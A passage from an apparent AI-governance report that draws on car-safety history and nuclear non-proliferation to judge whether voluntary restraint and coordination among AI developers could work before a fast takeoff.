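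Ronan disputes that the safety campaign hurt Ford's sales. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Between 11 and 14 percent of Ford's customers ordered seat belts, depending on the count. Suppliers who had been making about 50 buckles a month received orders for 1,000 a day. These figures can't prove that the campaign helped, because nobody knows how the same cars would have sold without it, but they give little reason to think it hurt sales. Critics of the industry, including Ralph Nader, said instead that GM had pressed Ford to end the campaign because talk of crashes put people off driving. Whatever the reason, Ford stopped promoting safety equipment that its customers were buying, though it still offered the equipment the following year.

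Ronan calculates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts that followed caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths. This is much too high, because it relies on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would halve the 40,000 deaths a year, which would require nearly everybody to wear them. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), another NHTSA study, reports that fewer than 15 percent of Americans wore belts as late as 1983 (FMVSS are the federal safety standards for vehicles). With 15 percent wearing belts, Ford's estimate implies about 30,000 unnecessary deaths over the ten years, and fewer still after allowing for older cars without belts.

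The 1956 models did provide useful evidence. Cornell University researchers studied thousands of accidents involving them and found that doors came open up to 60 percent less often and that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries. After that, nobody could plausibly say that a mass-market car couldn't have these features.

### Volvo gives away a better belt

Seat belts in the 1950s were not very good. Some crossed only the hips, and others crossed the chest diagonally with a buckle at rib height, where it could injure soft organs in a crash. Nils Bohlin, an engineer Volvo hired from the aircraft industry, combined a lap belt and a diagonal belt into one that a driver could fasten with one hand. Volvo applied for a patent in August 1958. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office was unsure whether to grant it because another three-point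 belt already existed. Volvo made the belt standard in the front seats of its cars in the Nordic countries in 1959 and everywhere else by 1963.

Volvo also let every other manufacturer use the design free of charge. The company dates this decision to the belt's introduction, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places it around 1963. Volvo gave up licence fees and the chance to be the only company with the best belt, but it didn't have to build slower cars or fewer of them. Its estimates of the lives saved, from hundreds of thousands to over a million, are for the belt itself. Sharing the design must have saved fewer, because other makers could have paid for a licence or designed a belt of their own. Free use probably spread good belts some years sooner, but nobody can say how many lives that saved.

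Seat belts also protect only the people who wear them. West Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and made wearing them compulsory in 1976. But *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), reports that only about 60 percent of people wore them until August 1984, when the government introduced a fine of 40 marks. The rate then rose to over 90 percent. In the United States, Kahane finds only one abrupt improvement in vehicle safety in half a century, between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to buckle belts that had been in their cars for years.

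### From appeals to a law

American doctors first asked car makers to act voluntarily. In 1954 the American Medical Association recommended that manufacturers consider fitting seat belts to all cars. Ronan reports that by the end of 1955 a delegate at one of the association's meetings was calling for federal regulation instead. Congress took another decade to agree. A U.S. Department of Transportation history lists the belief that the industry should set its own standards among the old "truths" that had failed by the time annual road deaths approached 50,000.

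In 1966 the industry made one more offer when John Bugas, a Ford vice-president, proposed to the Senate that car makers police their own safety through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman, Time reported. The Senate passed a safety bill 76 to 0, and the House passed one 371 to 0. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9. According to the University of Delaware, the act was much stricter than the administration's original bill.

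Earlier voluntary work still influenced the law. The U.S. Department of Transportation testified in 1969 that the first federal standards had to be based on standards that already existed when the act passed. Engineers had spent years writing specifications that no company had to follow, and regulators could now make them compulsory. The first federal standards took effect in 1968, less than two years after the act was signed.

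The new agency did not keep up that pace. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst describe how NHTSA lost badly when manufacturers challenged its rules in court. By their account, it had largely given up writing rules by the mid-1980s and turned to recalls of defective cars. Consumer ratings filled some of the gap. NHTSA began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s, and the insurers' research group IIHS started its own tests in 1995 to encourage designs that went beyond federal standards. Manufacturers aren't legally required to score well, but buyers can see the results.

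### How many lives did makers save by choice?

Simons and colleagues estimate that vehicle safety technologies saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to federal standards, and the remaining 310,000 or so to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release about the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

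To divide the credit, the researchers counted as voluntary the share of new vehicles that already had a technology just before NHTSA proposed to require it, and held that share constant in all later years. If 30 percent of new vehicles had the technology before the proposal and 100 percent had it two years later, they would credit the law with the other 70 percent from then on.

| Year | Lives saved | By voluntary equipment | By federal standards | Voluntary share |
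|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 812 | 669 | 143 | 82% |
| 1986 | 8,573 | 4,203 | 4,370 | 49% |
| 2019 | 40,099 | 12,376 | 27,723 | 31% |

Safety equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily provided most of the benefit at first, but legally required equipment overtook it in 1986. The number of lives saved by voluntary equipment kept growing, partly because more people wore their seat belts. By the study's figures, required equipment returned about $19 in benefits for every dollar it cost, compared with $14 for voluntary equipment.

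This division of credit between manufacturers and the law is rough. If manufacturers would have gone from 30 to 60 percent without a rule, they should get 30 of the 70 percentage points credited to the law. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the early equipment may not have met the later standard, which would mean manufacturers got too much credit. Some manufacturers may also have acted early because they expected a rule, and many of the lives credited to voluntary measures depended on state laws that made people wear seat belts. The 310,000 figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many lives manufacturers would have saved without any regulation.

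### Two promises with deadlines

Half a century after the 1966 act, regulators were again asking carmakers for voluntary commitments. NHTSA had begun to use them alongside its usual rules to bring life-saving technologies into use sooner (Congressional Research Service, 2017). In March 2016, twenty manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2022. These systems brake when the car is about to hit something and the driver doesn't react.

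The manufacturers kept their promise. By 2023 all twenty were fitting the system to at least 95 percent of the light vehicles the promise covered. NHTSA had expected the agreement to achieve this about three years sooner than a rule would have. But the promise set a low standard, which a car could meet by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a single low-speed test. Safety campaigners had wanted a binding rule instead, and when NHTSA issued one in 2024, it required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians, even in the dark.

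An earlier European promise, on carbon dioxide emissions, fell short. In 1998 the European car makers' association promised to cut the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for all new cars in the European Union fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, only 70 percent of the promised cut. The European Commission had recognised in 2007 that the promise would fail. A law passed in 2009 set a limit of 130 grams for 2015, with fines for companies that missed their targets, and the average in 2015 was about 120.

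Official emissions fell about twice as fast after 2008 as before, but the law deserves less credit than this suggests. The figures come from laboratory tests, and manufacturers got better at those tests. New cars emitted less than 10 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, but about 40 percent more by 2015. Even a binding limit can fail if companies learn to pass the test without serving its purpose.

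The braking promise was easier to keep than the emissions promise because the technology was already on sale, protected the people who paid for it, and improved a car's safety rating. Lower emissions mostly benefit other people, and manufacturers could earn more by selling heavier and more powerful cars. AI restraint is more like the emissions promise, because a company that delays a model bears most of the loss itself but gets only a small part of the benefit of a safer world.

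### Limits on speed and power

None of these measures required manufacturers to make less capable cars. The closest equivalent to capability restraint is a limit on a car's speed or power. From the late 1980s, by most accounts, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Audi had an informal understanding that they would electronically limit most of their cars to 250 kilometres per hour. One aim was to discourage the government from imposing a general speed limit on the autobahns. Porsche did not take part. The understanding never formally ended, but the companies gradually weakened it by selling options that raised the limit.

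Japanese manufacturers had a similar arrangement from about 1989, declaring no more than 280 metric horsepower for any car sold in Japan. Some models were widely believed to produce more than that, so the agreement limited declared power more reliably than actual power. It lasted until 2004, when the industry association dropped it and Honda released a 300-horsepower car.

Both limits survived for years among fierce competitors, which suggests that rivals can sometimes hold back together. But the companies gave up little. Japan's highest legal speed was then 100 kilometres per hour, and few German drivers ever reached 250. The limits mainly stopped companies from competing over numbers in brochures, and there is no good evidence of how many lives they saved, if any. An AI company near a decisive strategic advantage would have to give up much more.

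A single company can also set a limit. In 2020 Volvo capped all its new cars at 180 kilometres per hour, partly to start a wider conversation about speeding, according to Volvo's *Safety is in our DNA*. Renault announced the same cap the following year. Most of the industry did not follow, although the cap is well above the legal limit in almost every country.

### When cooperation delayed protection

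Car makers have also cooperated to hold safety back. In late 1954 the American Standards Association, which coordinated voluntary technical standards, began work on a standard for seat belts. Ronan reports that the car makers' trade association, which GM dominated, objected that this was premature and would duplicate work by the Society of Automotive Engineers, and the project was abandoned. The society published recommendations in November 1955, but companies were free to ignore them. Early in 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands of belt. Two thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including some that car companies were offering as options on new Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

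In the best-known case, the US Justice Department sued the trade association and the four largest American car makers in January 1969, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment for reducing exhaust pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on such equipment without charge. According to the government, they had also agreed not to install it before a date they had all accepted. Under those terms, no company could gain by being first or needed to worry about falling behind. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt, and the settlement forbade such agreements.

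Events in California support the government's account. The manufacturers had said they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by independent suppliers, and under California law that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The manufacturers then fitted their own systems in time.

Volvo and the American companies both let competitors use their patents for free, with opposite results. Any manufacturer could fit Volvo's belt at once and advertise it. The alleged pollution agreement held every company to the same timetable, so sharing the patents removed a reason to hurry. An agreement among AI companies that nobody will move first would be useful if it covered dangerous capabilities, but harmful if it covered safeguards, such as tests for deception or protection against theft. A company could also describe a delay in fixing a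 known fault as caution.

### Learning from crashes

Car makers and regulators learned which safety measures worked largely by counting deaths. Kahane reports that NHTSA has published 82 evaluations of safety technologies since 1975, based on statistical analysis of real crashes. These evaluations usually compare vehicles built just before a model received a new device with those built just after.

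It takes data on many deaths to tell whether a safety device works. Suppose a device reduces deaths by 12.1 percent, like the steering column in Kahane's example. If 1,000 people die in the older cars and 879 in the same number of newer ones, the difference is 121, while chance would typically account for a difference of about 43. The device has almost certainly helped. If only 50 die in the older cars and 44 in the newer ones, the difference is 6 and chance would typically account for about 10, so nobody can tell whether the device helped. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control of a skidding car, was on sale by 2002, but NHTSA had to leave it out of its 2004 estimate of lives saved because cars with it hadn't been on the road long enough.

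Crashes also revealed mistakes in the safety equipment. Early air bags inflated with enough force to kill some children and small adults in minor collisions, and manufacturers redesigned them for their 1998 and 1999 models. Engineers had tested the air bags beforehand, but they did not fully understand the fault until people had died.

This process works for cars because crashes are frequent, police record them, and each one kills at most a few dozen people, which leaves others able to investigate. Many failures of present-day AI are similar. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does limited harm, and developers can count such cases and check whether a new version produces fewer. The car analogy fits these failures well, and it would fit better if companies published their incident figures.

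The comparison with car safety fails for a fast takeoff, which may allow no second attempt. Even if people survived the first serious failure, they would have only days or months to learn from it. The first federal car standards took effect in 1968, but by 1975 vehicle technology had reduced the risk of death by less than 10 percent from its 1960 level, because many older cars were still in use. AI companies can replace a model much faster than drivers replace their cars, but they can't gather evidence about rare disasters any faster unless tests can substitute for the disasters.

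The benefits of car safety are also local, which may not be true of AI safety. A seat belt in a Volvo protects its wearer even if no other manufacturer fits one. If half of all cars have a good safety device, people get roughly half the possible benefit. Small steps by individual car makers therefore added up, but in a race to a singleton, the winner's safeguards may be the only ones that matter.

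### What could still carry over to AI

A company can show that a measure is practical without a disaster to learn from. California's independent suppliers undermined the car makers' claim that they needed more time, and an AI company can undermine its rivals' objections to a measure by adopting it and staying in business. For example, METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic make it harder for another developer to say that outside assessors can't work with confidential data. That would remain true even if Anthropic later stopped inviting assessors in.

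Sharing designs could help too, but only if other companies have a reason to use them. Volvo's belt was cheap and didn't make a car any slower. A monitoring system that added little to the cost of running a model might spread the same way. A method that doubled training time probably wouldn't spread without a law, even if its inventor shared it freely.

The car makers' voluntary standards may be their most useful precedent for a faster-moving technology such as AI. If AI suddenly became more dangerous, a legislature would have no time to design tests, but it could make existing ones compulsory, roughly as regulators did for cars after 1966. However, a weak standard written by the companies could then become a weak law, and lawmakers in a hurry might not notice.

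All of this has to happen before takeoff begins, and carmakers were slow even when they were willing. The first federal standards came twelve years after Ford's optional belts. NHTSA preferred the braking promise to a rule because it would be quicker, but manufacturers still had six and a half years to fit a device they were already selling.

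## What does nuclear non-proliferation show about restraint when stakes are extreme?

Nuclear weapons have spread to far fewer states than people once feared, partly because some governments and scientists chose to hold back. The nuclear record is a better test than the car industry of whether restraint can last when the prize is enormous, because car makers never had to give up anything that could decide a war. It suggests that AI developers might hold back too, but the strength of that analogy depends on whether those governments and scientists acted by choice and whether they gave up anything they badly wanted.

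### Fewer nuclear states than expected

In early 1963 four states had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy, who was trying to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, gave the best-known warning that others might follow. In *The President's News Conference* of March 21, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether India's single test in 1974 counts. That total includes Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the four from 1963 plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

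The number of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes is better evidence of restraint than the gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome. That gap does not measure restraint, because Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" and had every reason to make it sound alarming. States have considered or started between 31 and 38 programmes. If nine of these led to today's arsenals, states gave up between 22 and 29, or about three quarters.

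Limiting the number of nuclear-armed states did not stop those states from racing to build more weapons. The world's arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, almost all of them American or Soviet. SIPRI puts the total in January 2026 at 12,187.

### Physicists try to keep a secret

The earliest attempt at restraint came before anyone knew whether a bomb was possible. At the end of 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps an explosion. On February 2, 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few able to look for those neutrons. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had proposed that physicists in England, France and America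 discuss any such result privately and publish nothing.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs these events from letters and interviews. In his letter, Szilard said a cable might follow if American scientists agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in New York, had just found the same. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong in principle but agreed to go along with the majority, and the New York physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

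On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, though he doubted that a bomb was likely or that the secret could be kept. A rival group in Washington also agreed. Only the French refused, and on April 22 *Nature* published their estimate that each nucleus that splits releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously, and scientists in both Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

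Joliot's team had never promised to withhold its results. It feared losing credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. It also doubted that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as it knew, by two refugees. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The French had also seen a news report implying that the Washington group had already published the crucial result, but that group had found a different kind of neutron, released too late and in too small a number to sustain a chain reaction. The plan needed every capable laboratory to take part, and it failed because one did not, even though that laboratory's members feared Hitler as much as Szilard did.

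A second attempt worked. In June 1940, with France collapsing, the physicist Gregory Breit asked American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government involvement.

By then physicists in New York were already withholding one result that may have mattered a great deal. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when it was suggested that they keep this secret, but gave way when a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart suggests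 that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, since Germany put far fewer resources into a bomb than the United States did, but the secrecy, though late and partial, clearly denied German scientists something useful.

However, the physicists continued their research while withholding their papers, and several of them went on to build the bomb. Their silence protected a lead without slowing their own work, so it is better evidence for guarding dangerous AI methods than for pausing a training run.

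Stopping publication can also reveal the secret it is meant to protect. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) recounts that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission. He correctly guessed that scientists in those countries were working on it, and in April he wrote to Stalin to ask for a Soviet project. Stalin approved one late that year. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought the letter might have played some role but said the cause was still unclear. Serious work began only after the war in Europe had ended. If an AI company suddenly stopped publishing on a line of research, rivals could similarly guess that it was still working on it.

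### The testing moratorium of 1958–61

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each acted on its own declaration, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice first. France, which had no part in the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

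The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, and two months later exploded the largest bomb in history, with a force of about 50 million tons of TNT. The United States restarted its own tests within two weeks of the first Soviet one. In 1962 the nuclear states carried out more tests than in any other year.

The moratorium had lasted 34 months between bitter enemies, longer than many sceptics of voluntary restraint would predict. But a large series of tests takes months to prepare, and foreign instruments could detect explosions far more easily than preparations. A state could therefore keep its promise while secretly preparing to break it. Likewise, an AI company could observe a pause in training while assembling data, chips and code for a much larger run.

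Negotiations continued after the collapse. In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that the two sides had accepted inspections in principle and were arguing about whether there should be seven or three. In June he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On August 5 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests, the kind that would have required them. France and China did not sign.

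The treaty banned the kinds of tests that governments could detect from a distance and do without. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. States have carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, most of them after 1963.

A later moratorium has lasted much longer. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which also covers underground tests, has never come into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not. Yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion. The other nuclear-armed states held back by choice, with a worldwide network of sensors to detect cheating. They could also maintain their weapons without new explosions by using computer simulations and decades of old test data. This restraint is now under strain. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and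 Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States accuses China of a banned test in 2020, while China says it honours its moratorium.

### Disarming by example

The most encouraging case for voluntary restraint comes from the last months of the Soviet Union. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He acted without a treaty, which would have taken years, and asked the Soviet Union to make the same cuts. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Together they took thousands of warheads out of service.

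Neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and Western governments have never been able to confirm that Russia finished its share. The two leaders also had an unusually strong common interest, since the Soviet Union was falling apart and anyone could have ended up with its small, portable warheads. Most importantly, both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, so either would have gained almost nothing important by cheating.

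This fits a pattern that should worry anyone hoping for similar gestures over AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. When states agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, the strongest of them had nuclear weapons, which were more useful, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. The United States accepted limits on missile defence when it did not work well, and left the treaty once the technology looked more promising. The 1963 treaty and the 1991 cuts fit the same pattern. The 1958 moratorium is a partial exception, since the three states gave up all testing for a while, but it was also the arrangement that collapsed.

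South Africa went further than any of them by building six bombs and then dismantling them all between 1990 and 1991. It is the only state to have given up a complete arsenal that it built itself. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk publicly revealed the programme in March 1993. International inspectors checked its records and facilities.

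By then the bombs had lost most of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the South African government wanted to escape its isolation over apartheid. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a black majority government. South Africa shows that a state can give up a decisive weapon and prove it to outsiders, but it did so after the danger had passed, and defenders of voluntary restraint need examples from when the temptation is greatest.

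South Africa's case also shows how hard it can be to detect a nuclear weapons program. A Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, and foreign pressure stopped the test, but outsiders did not know for certain that the bombs existed until de Klerk said so. Emery-Xu and colleagues' description of the weapons as built entirely undetected is therefore a little too strong.

### How much did the treaty achieve?

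The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear power. The treaty has 191 members (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

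Only one state has therefore joined the treaty and later built a working bomb. But members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect, because states that don't want nuclear weapons lose little by joining. Suppose that 80 out of 100 states don't want a bomb and all join, while half of the 20 that are tempted also join. Suppose also that half of the tempted states start a programme, whether or not they are members. Five of the 90 members (6 percent) and five of the ten non-members (50 percent) will then have a programme. Non-members are nine times as likely to have one, even though the treaty had no effect.

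Researchers can isolate the treaty's effect only by comparing states that were about equally tempted to seek nuclear weapons. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do this by using the other treaties each state had joined to estimate how willing it was to take on such commitments. After allowing for this, they still found that states in the non-proliferation treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their result is the best reason to think that the treaty made a difference, but it can't be conclusive, because a government's secret ambitions may not show in its record on other treaties.

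The small number of nuclear states has other explanations. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for defence, to end their weapons programmes. Cost also kept states from building weapons. Making the material for a bomb takes large, specialised plants, and a government might spend years building them only to find that a neighbour had done the same.

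These explanations overlap with the treaty's effects. The United States learned from inspections which allies to press, and a state could more easily do without a bomb if it had some assurance that its neighbours were doing the same. But most of the states that held back had another source of protection. If an AI company drops out of a race, nobody promises to protect it from its rivals or guarantees its survival.

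### The treaty in 2026

The arrangement is now in poor shape. The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and on May 22, 2026 their conference ended without an agreed document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear states disagreed about much else, but worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, had expired in February. SIPRI expects the total number of warheads, which has fallen since the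 Cold War, to start rising in the coming years.

The members' legal obligations continue whether or not a conference succeeds, and the next one is due in 2031. Iran is the more urgent problem. Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento* (2026) reported in September that inspectors had not worked on the ground there for more than six months. The IAEA could no longer account for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from bomb material. Members of parliament had introduced a bill to leave the treaty. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reported that, according to the head of parliament's security committee, parliament would pass such a law quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw.

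A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. That gives other governments some time to respond to a state that still has to build a bomb. In a fast takeoff, a developer that gave the same notice might have superintelligence before the three months ended.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nevertheless lasted fifty-six years, a long time for a treaty of this kind. If an AI agreement lasted a tenth as long, researchers would gain more than five years. The treaty's present trouble weakens the claim that non-proliferation is a permanent solution, but a temporary solution would still be valuable to people who need time.

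### The American monopoly

From July 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No state has come closer to a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States arguably had one briefly and could have used it to establish lasting dominance. They credit it with restraint, but see no reason to assume that whoever first builds transformative AI would show the same.

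Restraint was only part of the reason. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. It had brought most of its soldiers home, and its voters had little appetite for another long war so soon after the last one.

American leaders also misjudged how long their monopoly would last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build a bomb, though Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the American one, argued convincingly that it soon would. A leader who expects a monopoly to last has no reason to exploit it quickly. AI companies know that their rivals are only months behind, so the leading company in a takeoff would feel much more pressure to act before it lost its advantage.

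The United States did consider giving up its monopoly. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a group of officials and scientists, proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, including the uranium mines. The group had unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspecting national programmes, because rival states would not trust it. A version of the plan went to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union would not accept it while the United States kept its bombs. The plan would have created something like a singleton for one technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the idea is worth reconsidering for AI, though they warn that a state could capture such a body and use its power against everyone else.

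The monopoly also ended because having bombs does not make a country much better at building them. Suppose two states can each build 50 bombs a year and one starts four years before the other. A year after the second state starts, the first has 250 bombs to its rival's 50. Fifteen years later it has 1,000 to its rival's 800, and the head start hardly matters. An AI monopoly might not wear off by itself in this way. If two AI projects each double their ability every six months and one is a year ahead, the leader will stay four times as able for as long as this goes on. If greater ability also shortens the time to the next doubling, the leader will pull further away.

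Nuclear weapons could, however, help prevent an AI singleton. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block all its missiles. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off computer networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack. If Fearon is right, a state that won the AI race still could not safely conquer Russia or China. This is some reassurance about a singleton run by a government, but much less about a misaligned AI, which might not care about losing cities or might gain power without an invasion.

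### Uranium and computer chips

Nuclear inspection is possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and give off radiation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, point out that nuclear facilities are visible and the technology has few other uses. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets to learn what it was doing. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

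Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Few companies can make them, and large AI projects need a great many. But better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. If the requirement halves every six months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 3,000 in two and a half years, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller projects. The amount of uranium in a bomb has not shrunk at anything like this rate. A trained model is also a file, so unlike plutonium it can be copied, and a thief can run the copy on far fewer chips than it took to train the model.

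Controls on chips could still work for a few years, which might be longer than a fast takeoff lasts. If the most dangerous projects need huge data centres, outsiders can find them, but they would have more difficulty telling whether the chips inside were serving customers or training a successor model. Finding out would take inspectors on site or evaluators inside the company.

Compulsory inspection also separates the NPT from voluntary restraint by AI developers. States choose to join the treaty, but inspectors then visit their plants, and the IAEA can refer them to the UN Security Council, as it has done with Iran. A company that writes its own safety policy can change it and faces no such inspection or referral. The treaty is therefore evidence of what voluntary steps might lead to, but it doesn't show what they can do alone.

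### A club for AI powers

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the NPT for AI, which they call "NPT+". A few states would keep the most advanced AI, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for using it. Everyone else would get some of the economic benefits, for example by using models over the internet without having a copy.

Powerful states would find this easier to accept than limits on themselves, because it would protect their lead. They would also need less inspection, since a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first. Some of it can be done without anyone's consent, as the United States has shown by restricting exports of advanced chips largely by itself, using other countries' dependence on American design software. The drawbacks are the same as in the nuclear case: excluded states resent the arrangement, firms in member states want to sell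 to them, and members overlook cheating by their friends.

An AI club would reduce the danger from having many projects. In the earlier example of 20 projects with a 5 percent risk each, humanity's chance of survival was 36 percent. With three such projects, it would be 86 percent. But the members could still race each other. If racing raised each project's risk to 20 percent, the chance of survival would fall to 51 percent. At 29 percent per project, the club would be no safer than the 20 careful projects.

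Much therefore depends on whether the members' reasons for taking risks fade. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that such reasons faded with nuclear weapons. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, another thousand warheads added little, so both could agree on limits without giving up much. The same might happen with AI if developers learned to build safe systems that did everything their owners needed. But in a race to a singleton, each further step might be worth more than the last until one side won. A club does not reduce that danger, because it restrains everyone except the leaders, who are the most likely to start a fast takeoff.

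Nuclear arms control also relied on the threat of retaliation, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation involving transformative AI might make retaliation impossible. Bush could make the first move in 1991 because he could have recovered from misjudging Gorbachev. A company a few weeks from superintelligence might not be able to recover from misjudging a rival.

### Other technologies that people held back

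There are precedents for restraint besides nuclear non-proliferation. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped their plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, although an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Nobody built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller had in mind, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Governments gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because they were expensive and dangerous. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to develop machines that think, and spent the money on more practical computing.

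Any such list is probably too short, because weapons that nobody built leave few traces and people remember the failures of arms control much better. It also mixes very different motives. Some projects would not have worked, and dropping them showed good judgement rather than restraint. Others cost too much or lost out in bureaucratic disputes. Fear of the consequences, a treaty or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few cases.

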